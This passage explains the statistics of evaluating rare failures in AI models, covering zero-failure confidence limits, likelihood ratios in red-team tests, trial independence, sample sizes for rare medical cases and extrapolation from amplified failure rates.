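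If a model misses no critical evidence in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n when that limit is small. A model with no misses in 300 trials could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

Showing that a rare failure has become rarer is even harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts with no failures. This result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is only slightly more likely at the lower rate. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance.

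These calculations assume that trials are independent. Repeated answers to one question therefore don't count as separate trials, and items about the same drug or disease may not be independent either, because they may fail together. Jiang and colleagues estimate that they would need about 26,600 ultra-rare cases to certify 80% accuracy on the tenth of those cases where their system is most confident, and more after accounting for patients who share a disease. Even 26,600 is more than five times the number of cases in their full collection.

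Testers can use fewer cases if they choose more revealing ones. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The safe model is then nine times as likely to pass a single test. Equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts if the unsafe model failed only once in a thousand. To measure tail sensitivity, testers might use emergencies that are still developing, in which one unusual finding should change the decision. They would have to measure the failure rate in ordinary use separately, because it would differ from the rate on these hard cases.

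Counting failures directly takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted eight failures in 100,000 runs of one model, a rate of 0.008%. Its method measures the failure rate under conditions where failures are more common, then extrapolates to the rare case. This takes far fewer runs, but the estimate becomes less certain the further it extrapolates.
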